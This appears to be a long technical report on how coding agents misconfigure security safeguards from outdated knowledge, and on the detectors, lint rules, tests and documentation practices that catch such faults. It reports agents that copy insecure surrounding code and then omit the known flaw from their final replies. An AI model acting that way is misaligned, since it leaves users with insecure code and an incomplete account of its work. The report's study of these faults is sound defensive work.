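The compiler errors can't show how many failures came from outdated knowledge. Elsayed and colleagues attribute 41.3% of them to functions that don't exist, and give `generate_nonce()` as an example. But they recommend that function in one of their own prompts, and a program that compiled uses it. Some of the programs may have failed only because they lacked an import. The researchers also used a setting that makes a model's answers to the same prompt nearly identical, so the ten programs for each combination of model, method and prompt provide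 much less evidence than ten independent attempts would.

### Agents that can test and revise their code

A coding agent would probably fix most of the programs that failed to compile, because it can read the error and try again. But without documents, GPT-5.5 wrote only 61 invalid programs, compared with 373 that were valid but misused a security API. Compiling those 373 again would reveal nothing new, and tests would reveal little more unless they attempted something forbidden, such as connecting to a server with a false certificate.

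The agents in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* could use tools but still often wrote working code that was insecure. Their scores are not comparable with GPT-5.5's joint yield, because the benchmark covers many kinds of vulnerability and checks that the code works, not just that it compiles. Rapoport's authentication test is more relevant to outdated information, but it concerned a value in a configuration file, not the use of a security API.

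An agent might also miss the benefit that documents provided in Lu and colleagues' experiment, where the researchers put the passages in the prompt. An agent usually has to decide to look for them, and the agents that Gao and Chen studied seldom opened the API references in a repository. If an agent writes `1000` from memory, the login works and no error prompts it to search.

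## Detecting a misconfigured safeguard in code and settings

A program can run normally with a missing login check or a weak encryption setting, so a team has to look for such faults deliberately. The team can scan the code with a tool that finds known mistakes, require a safeguard in every file that needs one, or test whether the running program blocks what it should. These checks concern the fifth step of the path, in which nobody notices the fault. Researchers have evaluated misuse detectors mainly on code from public projects and app stores. None of the evaluations below measured how well a detector catches faults that a coding agent introduced by following outdated documentation.

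### Following a constant back to a key

Static analysis means examining code without running it. It can find mistakes such as an encryption key written directly into the program, where anyone who obtains the program can read it. These keys can be hard to detect because the key may be defined several functions away from the call that uses it.

Rahaman, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *CryptoGuard*, describe a detector for Java that follows the data backwards. Their example is spread over two classes, but the important steps fit in a few lines:

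```java
String key = Context.getProperty("pass.key");
if (key == null) key = "defaultkey";

byte[] keyBytes = key.getBytes("UTF-8");
new SecretKeySpec(keyBytes, "AES");
```

CryptoGuard analyses this code as follows.

1. It finds the call to `SecretKeySpec`, which creates a key, and starts from the argument `keyBytes`.
2. It searches backwards for the code that produced `keyBytes` and reaches the variable `key`.
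3. It finds every place that sets `key`, following the variable through other functions and classes where necessary.
4. It collects the constants along the way, which are `UTF-8`, `pass.key` and `defaultkey`.
5. It discards constants that can't be the key. `UTF-8` names a text encoding, and `pass.key` is the name of the setting to look up.
6. It reports `defaultkey`.

The program uses `defaultkey` only when nobody has set `pass.key`. A test on a computer with that setting would therefore never reveal the problem.

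CryptoGuard discards irrelevant constants, which removed 76% of the alerts in Apache projects and 80% in Android apps for the eight rules that look for constants. After this filtering, it raised 1,295 alerts in 46 Apache projects, and the researchers judged 1,277 of them correct (98.6% precision). One of these projects, Apache Ranger, used the same hard-coded default password in every copy. Its installation wiki did not mention this, so an administrator could have followed the wiki exactly and still left the password in place.

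CryptoGuard did much worse in *Industrial Experience of Finding Cryptographic Vulnerabilities in Large-scale Codebases* (2020), where only 22 of its 69 alerts on eleven codebases (32%) were correct. All 47 false alarms came from one rule, which flagged 48 uses of an ordinary random number generator and found only one real vulnerability. An ordinary generator is dangerous for making keys but harmless for choosing a random delay, so a detector's precision depends heavily on whether it can tell these uses apart.

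Neither study's precision figure measures how many mistakes CryptoGuard missed in these projects. To save time, CryptoGuard goes only one level deep into functions called along the path it traces, so it can miss a constant that lies deeper.

### Writing down the correct use

CryptoGuard looks for known mistakes. CrySL takes the opposite approach. It is a language in which cryptography experts describe the correct use of a class, and a checker then reports code that departs from the description. Krüger, Späth and colleagues (2017), in *CrySL*, give a rule for `KeyGenerator`, the Java class that generates keys. In simplified form, it looks like this:

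```
ORDER
  GetInstance, Init?, GenKey
CONSTRAINTS
  algorithm in {"AES", "Blowfish"}
  algorithm in {"AES"} => keySize in {128, 192, 256}
ENSURES
  generatedKey[key, algorithm]
```

The `ORDER` line requires a program to choose an algorithm, optionally set the key size, and then generate the key. The constraints list the permitted values. The last line marks the result as a properly generated key. The rule for Java's encryption class requires that mark, so the checker can report a program that encrypts with a key from an unapproved source even if the encryption call looks right.

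A CrySL rule can also forbid a function and name its replacement. For example, one constructor for `PBEKeySpec`, which is used to turn a password into a key, doesn't accept a salt, so the rule forbids it and names one that does. An agent with outdated knowledge could use a message naming the replacement to correct its code.

The two sets of rules sometimes disagree. The `KeyGenerator` rule permits the Blowfish cipher, but CryptoGuard flags Blowfish because it encrypts data in 64-bit blocks. A rule may also apply to only one implementation of an API. *Dealing with Variability in API Misuse Specification* (2021) labels its example rule as written for Java's default provider, the component that supplies the algorithms.

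### Four detectors for Go

Andersson and Monperrus (2026), in *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go*, ran four detectors on 328 open-source projects written in Go, a programming language common in server software. They sorted the detectors' rules into 14 kinds of misuse, such as short keys and disabled certificate checks.

| Detector | Kinds of misuse covered | Projects analysed | Alerts |
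|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 5 | 301 | 256 |
| Gopher | 13 | 253 | 1,266 |
| Gosec | 6 | 328 | 4,196 |
| Snyk Code | 4 | 328 | 1,755 |

The total of 7,473 alerts includes false alarms and counts a line once for each detector that flagged it, although the study describes the alerts as misuses. The alerts cover 6,152 separate locations, only 1.3% of which were flagged by all four detectors. For insecure random numbers, Gosec raised 2,517 alerts, Snyk Code 17 and CodeQL 14. Gopher raised none, although its makers list this misuse among those it can detect.

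The study can't give precision or recall because there was no complete list of the real misuses in these projects. The researchers read small samples of alerts instead. Among alerts about encrypted connections, three of the five sampled that only Gosec raised were false, while all five sampled that every detector raised were correct. Agreement between detectors was less useful for short keys, where four of the five alerts that three detectors raised were in mock or example code. The fifth was a genuinely weak key that Gopher had missed.

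Gopher also failed to analyse 75 of the projects. If an automated build checks only for alerts, a crashed detector looks the same as a clean result.

### Misuses written in unusual ways

Detectors can also miss a mistake they have a rule for if the programmer writes it in an unexpected form. Olaiya and Nadkarni (2025), in *From base cases to backdoors*, collected 140,431 uses of two Java security functions from 20,508 Android apps, most of which control smart devices. They read 5,704 of those uses and found 96 different forms. Some apps assembled an algorithm's name from pieces while running, and others fetched it from a part of the app written in another language.

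They then put 23 of the simplest forms into small test apps with insecure values and ran six detectors on the apps, including CryptoGuard and CogniCrypt (which checks code against CrySL rules).

- At least one detector caught the misuse in 5 forms.
- Detectors caught it only partly in 6 forms, for example by flagging some variants and missing others.
- No detector caught it in the remaining 12.

The 12 missed forms made up 12,876 (22%) of the 59,002 real uses that the 23 forms represented. Some of those uses were secure, so this percentage does not measure how many real misuses detectors miss. For four of the 12, CogniCrypt at least reported that it could not analyse the code, so a person would know to look at it.

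Some insecure code looks like a working safeguard. Olaiya and Nadkarni found that of 1,632 certificate checks that confirmed a certificate had not expired, 62.5% checked nothing else. An app with such a check accepts an impostor's certificate as long as its date is valid. Detectors often look for certificate checks that contain no code, so a few useless lines can be enough to hide the fault. Olaiya and Nadkarni did not test agent-written code, which may be more conventional than the programmers' code in their study and therefore easier for detectors to assess.

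### Language models as detectors

A language model can judge such code without a rule for each form of misuse. Andersson and Monperrus summarise three comparisons of models with rule-based detectors for Java and conclude that the models covered more kinds of misuse but raised more false alarms. All three comparisons date from 2024 and tested models such as GPT-4o mini, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

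A stronger model may still approve a misconfigured safeguard if its training data is out of date. If an agent wrongly treats `clerkMiddleware()` as protecting every page, a second agent running the same model will probably make the same mistake. Olaiya and Nadkarni suggest having a model rewrite an unusual call in a simpler form, which a rule-based detector then checks. They did not test this idea, but it would leave the final judgement to a written rule that people can inspect and update.

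### Detectors go out of date too

CryptoGuard's rule for code that turns passwords into keys shows how a detector can become outdated. The rule flags code that uses fewer than 1,000 rounds, the minimum in an internet standards document. It would therefore pass a program with 1,000 rounds, far below OWASP's current 600,000. In the Apache projects, 42 of the rule's 43 alerts were correct, but that precision doesn't measure how much weak code the rule misses.

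A rule about logins could become outdated in the same way. Suppose a team wrote a check that passes any project whose middleware file calls Clerk's middleware function. This was reasonable for `authMiddleware()`, which protected every page in the recommended setup. If the team switches to `clerkMiddleware()` and updates the function's name in the check, the check still passes, but every page may be public.

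Lists of approved uses and lists of known mistakes fail differently as they become outdated. CrySL's `KeyGenerator` rule lists approved algorithms, so if Java adds a new secure algorithm, the rule will flag it until an expert adds it to the list. The false alarm will prompt someone to update the rule. But if researchers break an algorithm already on the list, the checker will keep passing it without warning. CryptoGuard lists known mistakes, so it will pass without warning any weak algorithm, old or new, that its makers have not yet listed.

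A team can test its detector by keeping a small piece of code that violates current advice, such as a password-hashing function with 1,000 rounds, and running the detector on it. If the detector raises no alert, its rules need updating.

### Requiring a login check in each page

Another approach is to treat a missing safeguard as an error. Clerk offers this for login checks, and it suits Clerk's new advice to put a check in every page. By November 2026, Clerk described middleware as "not the best place to protect routes" on its reference page for `clerkMiddleware()`. The page still had the bare call as its setup example but no longer included the statement that this call leaves all routes public.

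Clerk's tool is a lint rule, which an ordinary code-checking program applies while a programmer edits or before the team accepts a change. The setup that Clerk recommends protects everything except the sign-in and sign-up pages:

```js
protected: ['**'],
public: ['src/app/sign-in/**', 'src/app/sign-up/**'],
```

The rule examines each page, layout, request handler and Server Function in the protected folders and reports an error unless the code begins with a login check such as `await auth.protect()`. The result doesn't depend on what the middleware does by default, so if an agent omits the check from the invoice page on the assumption that the middleware has already done it, the rule still flags the page.

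#### A pattern that matches nothing

The patterns in this setup refer to folders, which don't always match web addresses. In Next.js, a folder name in parentheses groups pages without appearing in their address, so the page at `/dashboard` may be in `src/app/(app)/dashboard/`. If someone writes the pattern as `src/app/dashboard/**`, it matches no folders and the rule reports no errors. Clerk warns that this "can look like a fully protected slice". Similarly, the pyflow test command ran no tests but counted as a success.

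Protecting `**` and listing the exceptions avoids this problem. A mistake in an exception then causes an unwanted error on a public page, which someone will notice. A team can also temporarily remove the check from one page and confirm that the rule reports it as missing.

#### What the rule misses

The rule does not follow function calls into other files, so it raises a false alarm when a helper defined elsewhere, such as `withAuth()`, already protects a request handler. Clerk suggests turning the rule off for that line with a comment such as "Protected by withAuth()". That comment can become outdated. If someone later removes the check from `withAuth()`, the comment still keeps the rule from flagging the handler.

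The rule doesn't report some gaps. It skips Server Functions in a public folder, even if a protected page calls them. By default, it also skips layouts that contain both public and protected pages. It doesn't cover Next.js's older Pages Router, external services that the application calls, or authorization.

Clerk describes the rule as experimental and advises projects to fix its version, because a minor update may change how it works.

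### Testing the program while signed out

Neither a detector nor a lint rule shows what happens when someone opens the page. A test of behaviour does. It sends a request that the safeguard should block, then examines the response. Clerk documents what `auth.protect()` does when the visitor has not signed in:

| Request | Response to a signed-out visitor |
|---|---|
| A page | Redirect to the sign-in page |
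| A Server Action, such as submitting a form | Status 401 (not authenticated) |
| Another request, such as one for data | Status 404 (not found) |

The following test uses Playwright, a program that controls a browser. It assumes that the test database contains an invoice numbered INV-1042.

```ts
test('signed-out visitors cannot read invoices', async ({ page, request }) => {
  // The browser should end up at the sign-in page
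  await page.goto('/invoices')
  await expect(page).toHaveURL(/sign-in/)
  await expect(page.getByText('INV-1042')).toHaveCount(0)

  // Clerk should refuse a direct request for the data
  const response = await request.get('/api/invoices')
  expect(response.status()).toBe(404)
  expect(await response.text()).not.toContain('INV-1042')
})
```

The test checks where the browser ends up because Clerk sometimes redirects browsers through its own servers for reasons other than refusing access. The test also looks for the invoice itself because a status code can mislead. According to the Next.js documentation, if a page begins sending its response before the code refuses access, the response keeps the status 200, which normally means success.

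The 404 response causes a different problem, because a server also returns it for an address that doesn't exist. If an agent moves `/api/invoices` to a new address, the second half of the test will still pass without testing anything. The team therefore needs a companion test that signs in, requests the same address and finds INV-1042.

#### Catching the changed default

Suppose the shop relies on `authMiddleware()` and has no login check on its invoice page. Its instruction file contains the line "New pages need no login check of their own". An agent upgrades Clerk and replaces the old function with a bare `clerkMiddleware()`.

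| Check | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Search for vanished names in the instruction file's line | Pass | Pass |
| Compiler | Pass | Pass |
| Test that signs in and opens the invoices | Pass | Pass |
| Test that opens the invoices while signed out | Pass | Fail |

The documentation name checker passes the line because it contains no code names. The compiler accepts the new code because Clerk permits a call with no options. But the signed-out test fails because the browser stays on `/invoices` and displays the invoice. The test doesn't depend on how the default changed or whether anyone read the upgrade guide.

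#### Requests that need more care

Server Functions are harder to test because Next.js identifies them by an ID instead of an address. In Clerk's example, a function is stored in a protected folder. If a visitor calls it from a public page, the middleware checks that page's address and lets the request through. A test could record the request a signed-in browser sends, repeat it without the session data, and check for a 401 response.

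A page without its own check may still pass the signed-out test if its layout has one, because opening the page directly runs the layout. But Clerk's *Protect content from unauthenticated users* explains that moving between pages inside the application doesn't run the layout again. A stricter test is to sign in, open one page, end the session and then follow a link to another page. The lint rule is a simpler way to catch this fault, because it requires a check in the page as well.

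The expected responses can also become outdated. In June 2026, Clerk's documentation listed a 404 for signed-out requests for anything other than a page, and a 401 only for programs using machine tokens. By August, it also listed a 401 for Server Actions. It is unclear whether the software had changed or only its description. A test written from the June page could fail on a safe program, but the failure would be visible and someone could investigate it.

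Signed-out tests can't detect every fault in a login system. To test authorization, the team has to sign in as a second customer and request the first customer's invoice. The tests cover only listed pages, so a page that an agent adds later will have no test unless the team generates the list from the project's folders. The tests also miss a weak password setting, because logins still work.

### Checking the effective settings

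A program usually combines its settings files with environment variables (values that the operating system passes to it) and its own defaults. Reading one settings file may not reveal the effective settings, which are the values the program ends up using, because another source can override that file.

A team can have the program check these values against a short list of requirements at startup. In Rapoport's experiment, agents wrote a production file with `REQUIRE_AUTH` turned off. If the service had refused to start in production with that value, the mistake would have been obvious. The same check can find an unsafe default that nobody replaced. CryptoGuard could detect the default password in Apache Ranger's code, but not whether a particular administrator had changed it.

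This kind of check is especially useful for renamed settings. In version 5, Clerk renamed the environment variable `CLERK_API_KEY` to `CLERK_SECRET_KEY`. A file with the old name still appears to supply a key, even though a program that recognises only the new name won't use it. The team would notice, because a missing key would probably stop people from signing in. But if a vendor renames a setting that limits access, the program may keep running without the limit. A program that rejects unknown setting names at startup would catch both errors.

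A safeguard can fail even when its setting is correct. Andersson and Monperrus mention a flaw in Traefik, a program that directs web traffic to servers, in which turning certificate verification on disabled it. Checking the effective settings would have shown that verification was on, but connecting to a server with an invalid certificate would have revealed the fault.

Hosted services are harder to inspect because the provider applies the default. If a program omits the threshold for Gemini's content filter, inspecting the program shows only that it sent no value. Clerk's middleware has a debug option that writes logs while the application runs. These logs can help a developer find out why a request got through, but Clerk does not present them as a list of the settings in effect.

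### Which check catches which fault

The table applies the checks to four of Clerk's changes: removing `authMiddleware()`, renaming `CLERK_API_KEY`, reversing the default of `clerkMiddleware()`, and withdrawing the advice to check logins in middleware. The entries are inferred from how each check works, because nobody has tested all of the checks on these faults.

| Check | Removed call | Renamed setting | Changed default | Withdrawn advice |
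|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation name checker | Yes, if the text names the call and the code no longer does | Yes, under the same condition | No | No |
| Compiler | Yes | Usually not for environment variables | No | No, apart from a possible deprecation warning |
| Misuse detector | Only with a current rule | Only with a current rule | Only with a current rule | Only with a current rule |
| Clerk's lint rule | No | No | Yes, if the page has no check of its own | Yes, if the page has no check of its own |
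| Signed-out test with a signed-in companion | Yes, because the application fails | Yes, if signing in stops working | Yes | Only if the test skips the middleware |
| Check of effective settings | No | Yes | Only if the program reports its defaults | No |

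## Giving agents current documentation, and deciding which source to trust

Tests and detectors find a wrongly set safeguard after an agent has written it. Current documentation could prevent some of these faults, but only if the agent reads it and follows it over older text. The evidence in this section covers the third and fourth steps of the path, in which an agent takes in information and acts on it, and comes mostly from agents working in repositories. None of the studies gave an agent both an outdated and a current description of a safeguard.

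### Documentation inside the package

Next.js now installs its manual together with the software. Since version 16.2, which Next.js (2026) announced in March, every project that installs the framework also receives the documentation for that exact version, as plain text files in this folder:

```
node_modules/next/dist/docs/
```

The code change behind this, Next.js' *[AI] Ship bundled docs in next and generate AGENTS.md in create-next-app*, copies the documentation from the Next.js repository into the package at each build. A project's bundled documentation therefore matches its installed version of Next.js, even if that version is old.

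An agent also has to know that the folder exists. New projects come with an AGENTS.md file containing a short block that points to it. According to Next.js, the development server in version 16.3 and later adds this block to existing projects when it detects a coding agent, without changing the team's own instructions. For version 16.1 and earlier, Next.js offers a command that downloads the matching documentation and adds an index of it to AGENTS.md.

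This makes instruction files less likely to go stale, because the makers of Next.js maintain both the block and the manual. But these cover only Next.js, so if a shop's login check comes from Clerk, the agent still has to look up Clerk's default in Clerk's documentation.

### Vercel's tests

In January 2026, Vercel, which develops Next.js, tested whether such documentation helps. In *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, it gave agents coding tasks built around Next.js 16 features too new to be in the models' training data. Two of the features, `forbidden()` and `unauthorized()`, refuse access to a page. Most of the others concern caching and page loading.

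Vercel compared two ways of supplying the documentation. One was a skill, a package of documentation that the agent could open when it decided it needed help. The other was an index in AGENTS.md that listed the documentation files by folder, so the agent always had the list and could open any file on it. A task passed only if the code built and passed the lint checks and tests.

| What the agent had | Built | Satisfied the lint rules | Passed the tests | Passed all three |
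|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 84% | 95% | 63% | 53% |
| A skill | 84% | 89% | 58% | 53% |
| A skill and an instruction to use it | 95% | 100% | 84% | 79% |
| An index in AGENTS.md | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The skill made no difference on its own because agents did not open it in 56% of cases. An explicit instruction raised its use to over 95%, but the results depended on the wording. When Vercel told agents that they must use the skill first, they followed the documentation closely and missed parts of the project. In one task, they wrote the page correctly but left out a required change to the configuration file. Telling them to explore the project first fixed this.

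Vercel doesn't give the number of tasks, but all the percentages in the table are consistent with 19. If there were 19, the baseline passed 10, the skill with instructions passed 15 and the index passed all of them, so the index beat the better skill setup by only four tasks. Vercel also has an interest in showing that agents work well with Next.js, and it wrote the tasks, the documentation and the tests. However, Vercel had expected skills to beat the index.

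In the baseline, without documentation, agents' code built in 84% of tasks but passed the tests in only 63%, so in at least a fifth of the tasks the code compiled but didn't work as required.

Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* gives results from a later run with more agents, dated March 17, 2026. It tested 12 combinations of model and harness on 21 tasks. Without the documentation, success rates ranged from 19% (Kimi K2.5) to 86% (GPT 5.3 Codex and GPT 5.4). With it, every agent did better and four reached 100%, including Claude Opus 4.6, which rose from 71%.

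Those gains may be somewhat inflated. According to a footnote, the second column adds the tasks that passed once agents had the documentation, which suggests that it doesn't subtract tasks that passed only without it. The models are also several releases old. Within the same product line, the newer model usually had a higher baseline (Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 57% and Sonnet 4.6 passed 67%), so current models probably gain less.

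An index may not always beat a skill. In a small later experiment, the Next.js team recorded scores of 6 out of 7 with the bundled documentation and 7 out of 7 with a skill, but described the results as only directional.

### Tasks that give no hint

An agent has little reason to open the manual for a task that looks familiar, such as adding an invoice page.

Next.js' *Improve agents-md prompt to force doc retrieval*, the note on another code change, describes a test of this kind. The task was "Log every request to the console", which in Next.js 16 calls for a `proxy.ts` file. The prompt mentioned neither `proxy.ts` nor its predecessor, `middleware.ts`. The agents had the documentation index, with three different instructions above it:

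| Instruction | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| "Prefer retrieval-led reasoning" | 0% |
| "CRITICAL: MUST read docs" | About 20% to 40% |
| "What you remember is WRONG" | 100% (6 of 6) |

Under the mildest wording, agents kept creating `middleware.ts` from memory. Vercel had used the same wording in the tests where the index scored 100%, so a perfect score on tasks about new features doesn't guarantee that an agent will check the documentation for a familiar one. The mistake was harmless here because `middleware.ts` still runs in Next.js 16, but an agent that relied on outdated knowledge of a login check in the same way could cause more harm.

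Six runs of one task are weak evidence for any particular phrase, but Next.js adopted the blunter approach. The March release included the line "Your training data is outdated — the docs are the source of truth" for agents, and the current block begins "This is NOT the Next.js you know". These lines rank the documentation above the model's memory, but they don't cover a conflict between the documentation and the project's own code.

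Another option is to interrupt the agent when it acts on old knowledge, as the YUL hook does for version numbers. This works when a program can look up the right answer, which is much easier for a version number than for what a default setting does.

### What more documentation costs

Adding text to an agent's context doesn't always help. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) tested coding agents with and without instruction files, some written by models for popular repositories and others by developers for their own. The files did not generally raise the share of tasks solved, and they made the model over 20% more expensive to run on average. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no measurable gain in correctness on three Python repositories, although its data could not rule out a gain smaller than 10 to 15 percentage points. One way of supplying the context did reduce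 wasted test runs.

These results are compatible with Vercel's. Vercel chose tasks that depended on facts missing from the model's training data, and the index led the agent to those facts. Much of a typical instruction file covers things an agent can find by reading the code. Gloaguen found that repository overviews didn't help, but that agents followed specific instructions well. An instruction file is therefore most useful for facts and rules the agent can't find elsewhere, but those lines are also the most likely to mislead it when they are outdated.

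Someone has to maintain each added line and each automatic check that keeps the lines accurate. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi reports that one false alarm from such a check came back weeks later, and lists a background timer, meant to keep agents from editing out-of-date copies of files, among the fixes that caused new failures. Documentation that an agent fetches over the network also gives outsiders one more place to insert misleading text.

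### Reading a value again before using it

Version-matched documentation doesn't include a project's own current settings, such as whether authentication is turned on. In the Backslash tests, agents read an authentication setting, a developer then changed it, and the agents copied the old value. The simple remedy is for the agent to reread the file that contains the setting just before using the value, and researchers have tried to make the harness do this automatically.

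*CORVUS* (2026) fetches the latest contents of every relevant file before each step of the agent's reasoning. Without it, agents reread files fairly often. In one set of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, 26% of file reads (834 of 3,207) repeated an earlier one. Each repeat normally adds another copy to the context and leaves the old one there.

Liu and colleagues' system, Concord, instead records which file each piece of context came from, so that it can correct the text or require a new read when that file changes. The researchers also tried giving agents a tool that showed the changes and blocking them from answering until they had used it. This raised correct answers to between 77.5% and 95%, compared with 100% for Concord, and used far more tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

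The prototype detects only edits made through one editing tool. It would not detect a developer changing `REQUIRE_AUTH` in an ordinary text editor, which is essentially what happened in the Backslash test.

#### The gap between checking and acting

Even information an agent has just checked can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes this as a gap between the time of check and the time of use. For example, an agent might confirm that a manager has approved someone for administrator access, then grant the access after the manager has withdrawn the approval.

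Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested 16 operations on a database, including granting roles and disabling accounts. When they made the other change land exactly in the gap, a separate check followed by a write had an unsafe result in 45.5% of trials, the same as with no check at all. The better method puts the condition into the write itself:

```sql
-- Grant the role only if the approval still stands
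UPDATE accounts SET role = 'admin'
WHERE id = 17 AND approval = 'granted';
```

The database tests the condition and changes the record in one operation, so nobody can withdraw the approval in between. These writes had no unsafe results in 3,520 trials, but they protected only against hazards covered by their conditions. They stopped none of the five hazards that the researchers had left out.

A cruder method refuses the write if the record's version number has changed since the agent read it. This was also safe in those trials, but it blocked 80% of the writes in which the other change was harmless. No decisions led to an unsafe write when the surrounding program kept the version number, but 4.9% did when the model supplied it, because some models gave a different number from the one they had been given.

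These trials used prepared actions and single proposals from small models, so they test the database checks more than the agents. For a coding agent that writes a settings file, the closest equivalent to those checks is the startup check that stops a production service from running with authentication off, because it examines the value when the service uses it.

### Turning written instructions into checks

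A sentence in an instruction file can stay wrong for months because nothing runs it. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that turns sentences from these files into programs.

1. ContextCov splits the instruction file along its headings. "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" then applies only to tests of the backend, the part of the program that runs on the server.
2. A language model rewrites each instruction as a complete statement that makes sense without its headings.
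3. The model sorts the statements into those about commands, code patterns, the structure of the project, and matters of judgment.
4. A coding agent writes a short check for each statement in the first three groups. Developers can read and edit these checks.
5. While another agent works on the project, ContextCov runs the checks and returns an error that names any broken rule.

For example, the instruction file for Microsoft's VS Code editor forbids the command `npm run compile`. ContextCov places a small program in front of `npm` to block that command and print the rule. When a rule requires judgment, a language model reviews the code but can only issue a warning.

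Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python repositories. The final code followed all the checked rules in 88.3% of tasks with ContextCov, 67.0% when agents had only the instruction file, and 50.3% when a second model reviewed their work. Agents with ContextCov also fixed slightly more bugs, 172 compared with 159 for agents with only the instruction file.

The compliance figures favor ContextCov because they were measured with its own checks, and only its agents had seen the errors those checks produce. The checks are also sometimes wrong. People who reviewed a sample of 384 reported violations agreed with 82.8% of them. ContextCov interprets vague instructions strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks every competing tool throughout the project.

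#### How a blocked action exposes a stale line

An outdated instruction may go unnoticed when an agent follows it, but a check built from that instruction produces an error as soon as someone follows the current practice. If a team has moved from `npm` to `pnpm` but its instruction file still requires `npm`, the first `pnpm` command fails with a message that quotes the old rule. Someone then has to decide whether the command or the rule is wrong, and Sharma argues that either answer improves the repository.

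That argument assumes that someone investigates the error, but the error goes to the agent first, and the agent may comply with the old rule, as Codex CLI did when it rewrote working code to match an outdated file. Sharma suggests that an agent could propose a correction to the instructions, but the experiment included no deliberately outdated rules to test this.

Some outdated lines would never cause an error. For example, a page without a login check doesn't violate the line "New pages need no login check of their own." If ContextCov applied that line strictly, it might even reject a page that has a login check. A rule such as "Every page in the customer area must call `auth.protect()`" makes a much better test because breaking it produces an error. If the team later replaces that function, the outdated rule will also cause errors.

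### When the existing code is insecure

Xu and Wu tested their added sentence, which gives existing code priority over documentation, only in projects where the code was right. Code in real projects can also be wrong, and an agent that copies it will repeat its faults.

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents propagate vulnerabilities. They gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of the surrounding code.

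The first experiment had 96 tasks. In each, an agent had to build a new web service in a folder next to several finished ones. The new service didn't depend on its neighbors, and the prompt didn't mention them. The researchers attacked the new service to test its security. On average, insecure neighbors lowered the share of services that were both working and secure by 3.4 percentage points compared with having no neighbors, and secure neighbors raised it by 4.4. Agents mostly copied flaws that fitted their own task. Poor password protection was among the three kinds of flaw that spread most.

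The second experiment used real projects in C and C++, languages in which a missing size check can let a program read or write outside its own data. The researchers removed a piece of code where such a flaw had once existed and asked agents to write it again. Each project had two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere contained the check and one in which it didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code without the old flaw in 91% of its attempts when the similar code contained the check, and in 42% when it didn't.

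The five agents in this experiment had an average gap of 35.4 points. It varied with what the researchers added to the prompt:

| Added to the prompt | Gap between secure and insecure surroundings |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 to 49 points |
| An instruction to follow the repository's structure and style | 39 to 55 points |
| A warning about bugs in existing code, or a general reminder about security | 11 to 32 points |

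The second instruction closely resembles Xu and Wu's sentence, and it made agents more likely to repeat the flaw. The warnings helped, but every agent still did worse when the surrounding code was insecure. With the general reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the old flaw every time when the surrounding code was secure, but only 68% of the time when it was insecure. In the web service tasks, the warning about existing bugs also reduced the benefit of secure surrounding code. It seems to make agents rely less on all existing code, without helping them tell good code from bad.

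The large gaps come from 20 pairs of tasks that the researchers chose because each project contained similar code to copy. The 3.4-point effect may be closer to what happens when an agent doesn't need the surrounding code, but neither figure is an estimate of how often agents copy flaws in everyday work.

#### Agents often recognise the flaw afterwards

The agents often made the mistake despite being able to recognize it. Sun and colleagues took the flawed code that three agents had written in the second experiment and asked each agent whether its code contained bugs. On average, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, they cited similar flawed code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. A model's explanation of its own behavior may be unreliable, but this one is consistent with the experiment, in which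 changing the surrounding code changed the result.

When not asked about the flaw, three of the five agents never mentioned it in their final reply. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned it most often, for 11.8% of its flawed code. A separate review after the agent finishes is therefore worth trying. The researchers put the question only to agents that had written flawed code, so the results don't show how many false alarms such a review would raise on sound code.

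### Which source should prevail

When documentation and code disagree, it makes more sense for an agent to choose between them by the kind of statement in dispute than to always trust one. Mohammadi and colleagues showed that agents will write worse code when a written standard calls for it, and Sun and colleagues showed that they will copy worse code from their surroundings.

| Kind of statement | Example | What should prevail |
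|---|---|---|
| A description of the software | "We use `print` for progress messages" | The current code, or the installed version of the library |
| A rule for whoever does the work | "Run the tests before you commit" | The written rule, until the team changes it |
| A security requirement | "Only signed-in customers may see invoices" | The requirement, even if existing code breaks it |

When documentation describes what the code does, the code is good evidence of whether the description is accurate. But the code doesn't reliably show whether a rule still applies. A repository full of untested changes, for example, doesn't show that the team has stopped wanting tests. If existing code lacks a safeguard that a security requirement calls for, that may be a fault nobody has noticed.

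Many lines mix these kinds. "New pages need no login check of their own" looks like a rule, but it is safe only if a description behind it, that something else already checks every page, is still true. An agent could handle it in three steps:

1. Identify the requirement, in this case that only signed-in customers may see invoices.
2. Find out what enforces the requirement now, by reading the middleware file and the documentation or source code for the installed version of Clerk.
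3. Follow the line if something else clearly enforces the requirement. Otherwise, add the check and tell the user that the line appears to be outdated.

When the agent can't tell whether a check is needed, adding it is usually safer than leaving it out, because people will notice an unnecessary check. Changes that affect stored data need more care. For example, replacing an old password function can lock out existing users, so the agent should ask first.

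A team could write this into its instructions by limiting Xu and Wu's sentence to conventions and adding an exception for security. The exception might tell the agent never to omit a security check just because nearby code or documentation omits it, and to report the conflict. Nobody has tested this combination. Results from the warnings in Sun and colleagues' experiment suggest that it would reduce the problem without ending it, so the team would still need to test the new page while signed out.

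Some requirements, such as the number of hashing rounds for a password, also depend on knowledge outside the project. The agent needs current security guidance for these, whichever version of the software the project uses.

This approach works only if someone has written the requirement down. Few instruction files discuss security, so an agent will often have to infer from the code who is allowed to see an invoice.
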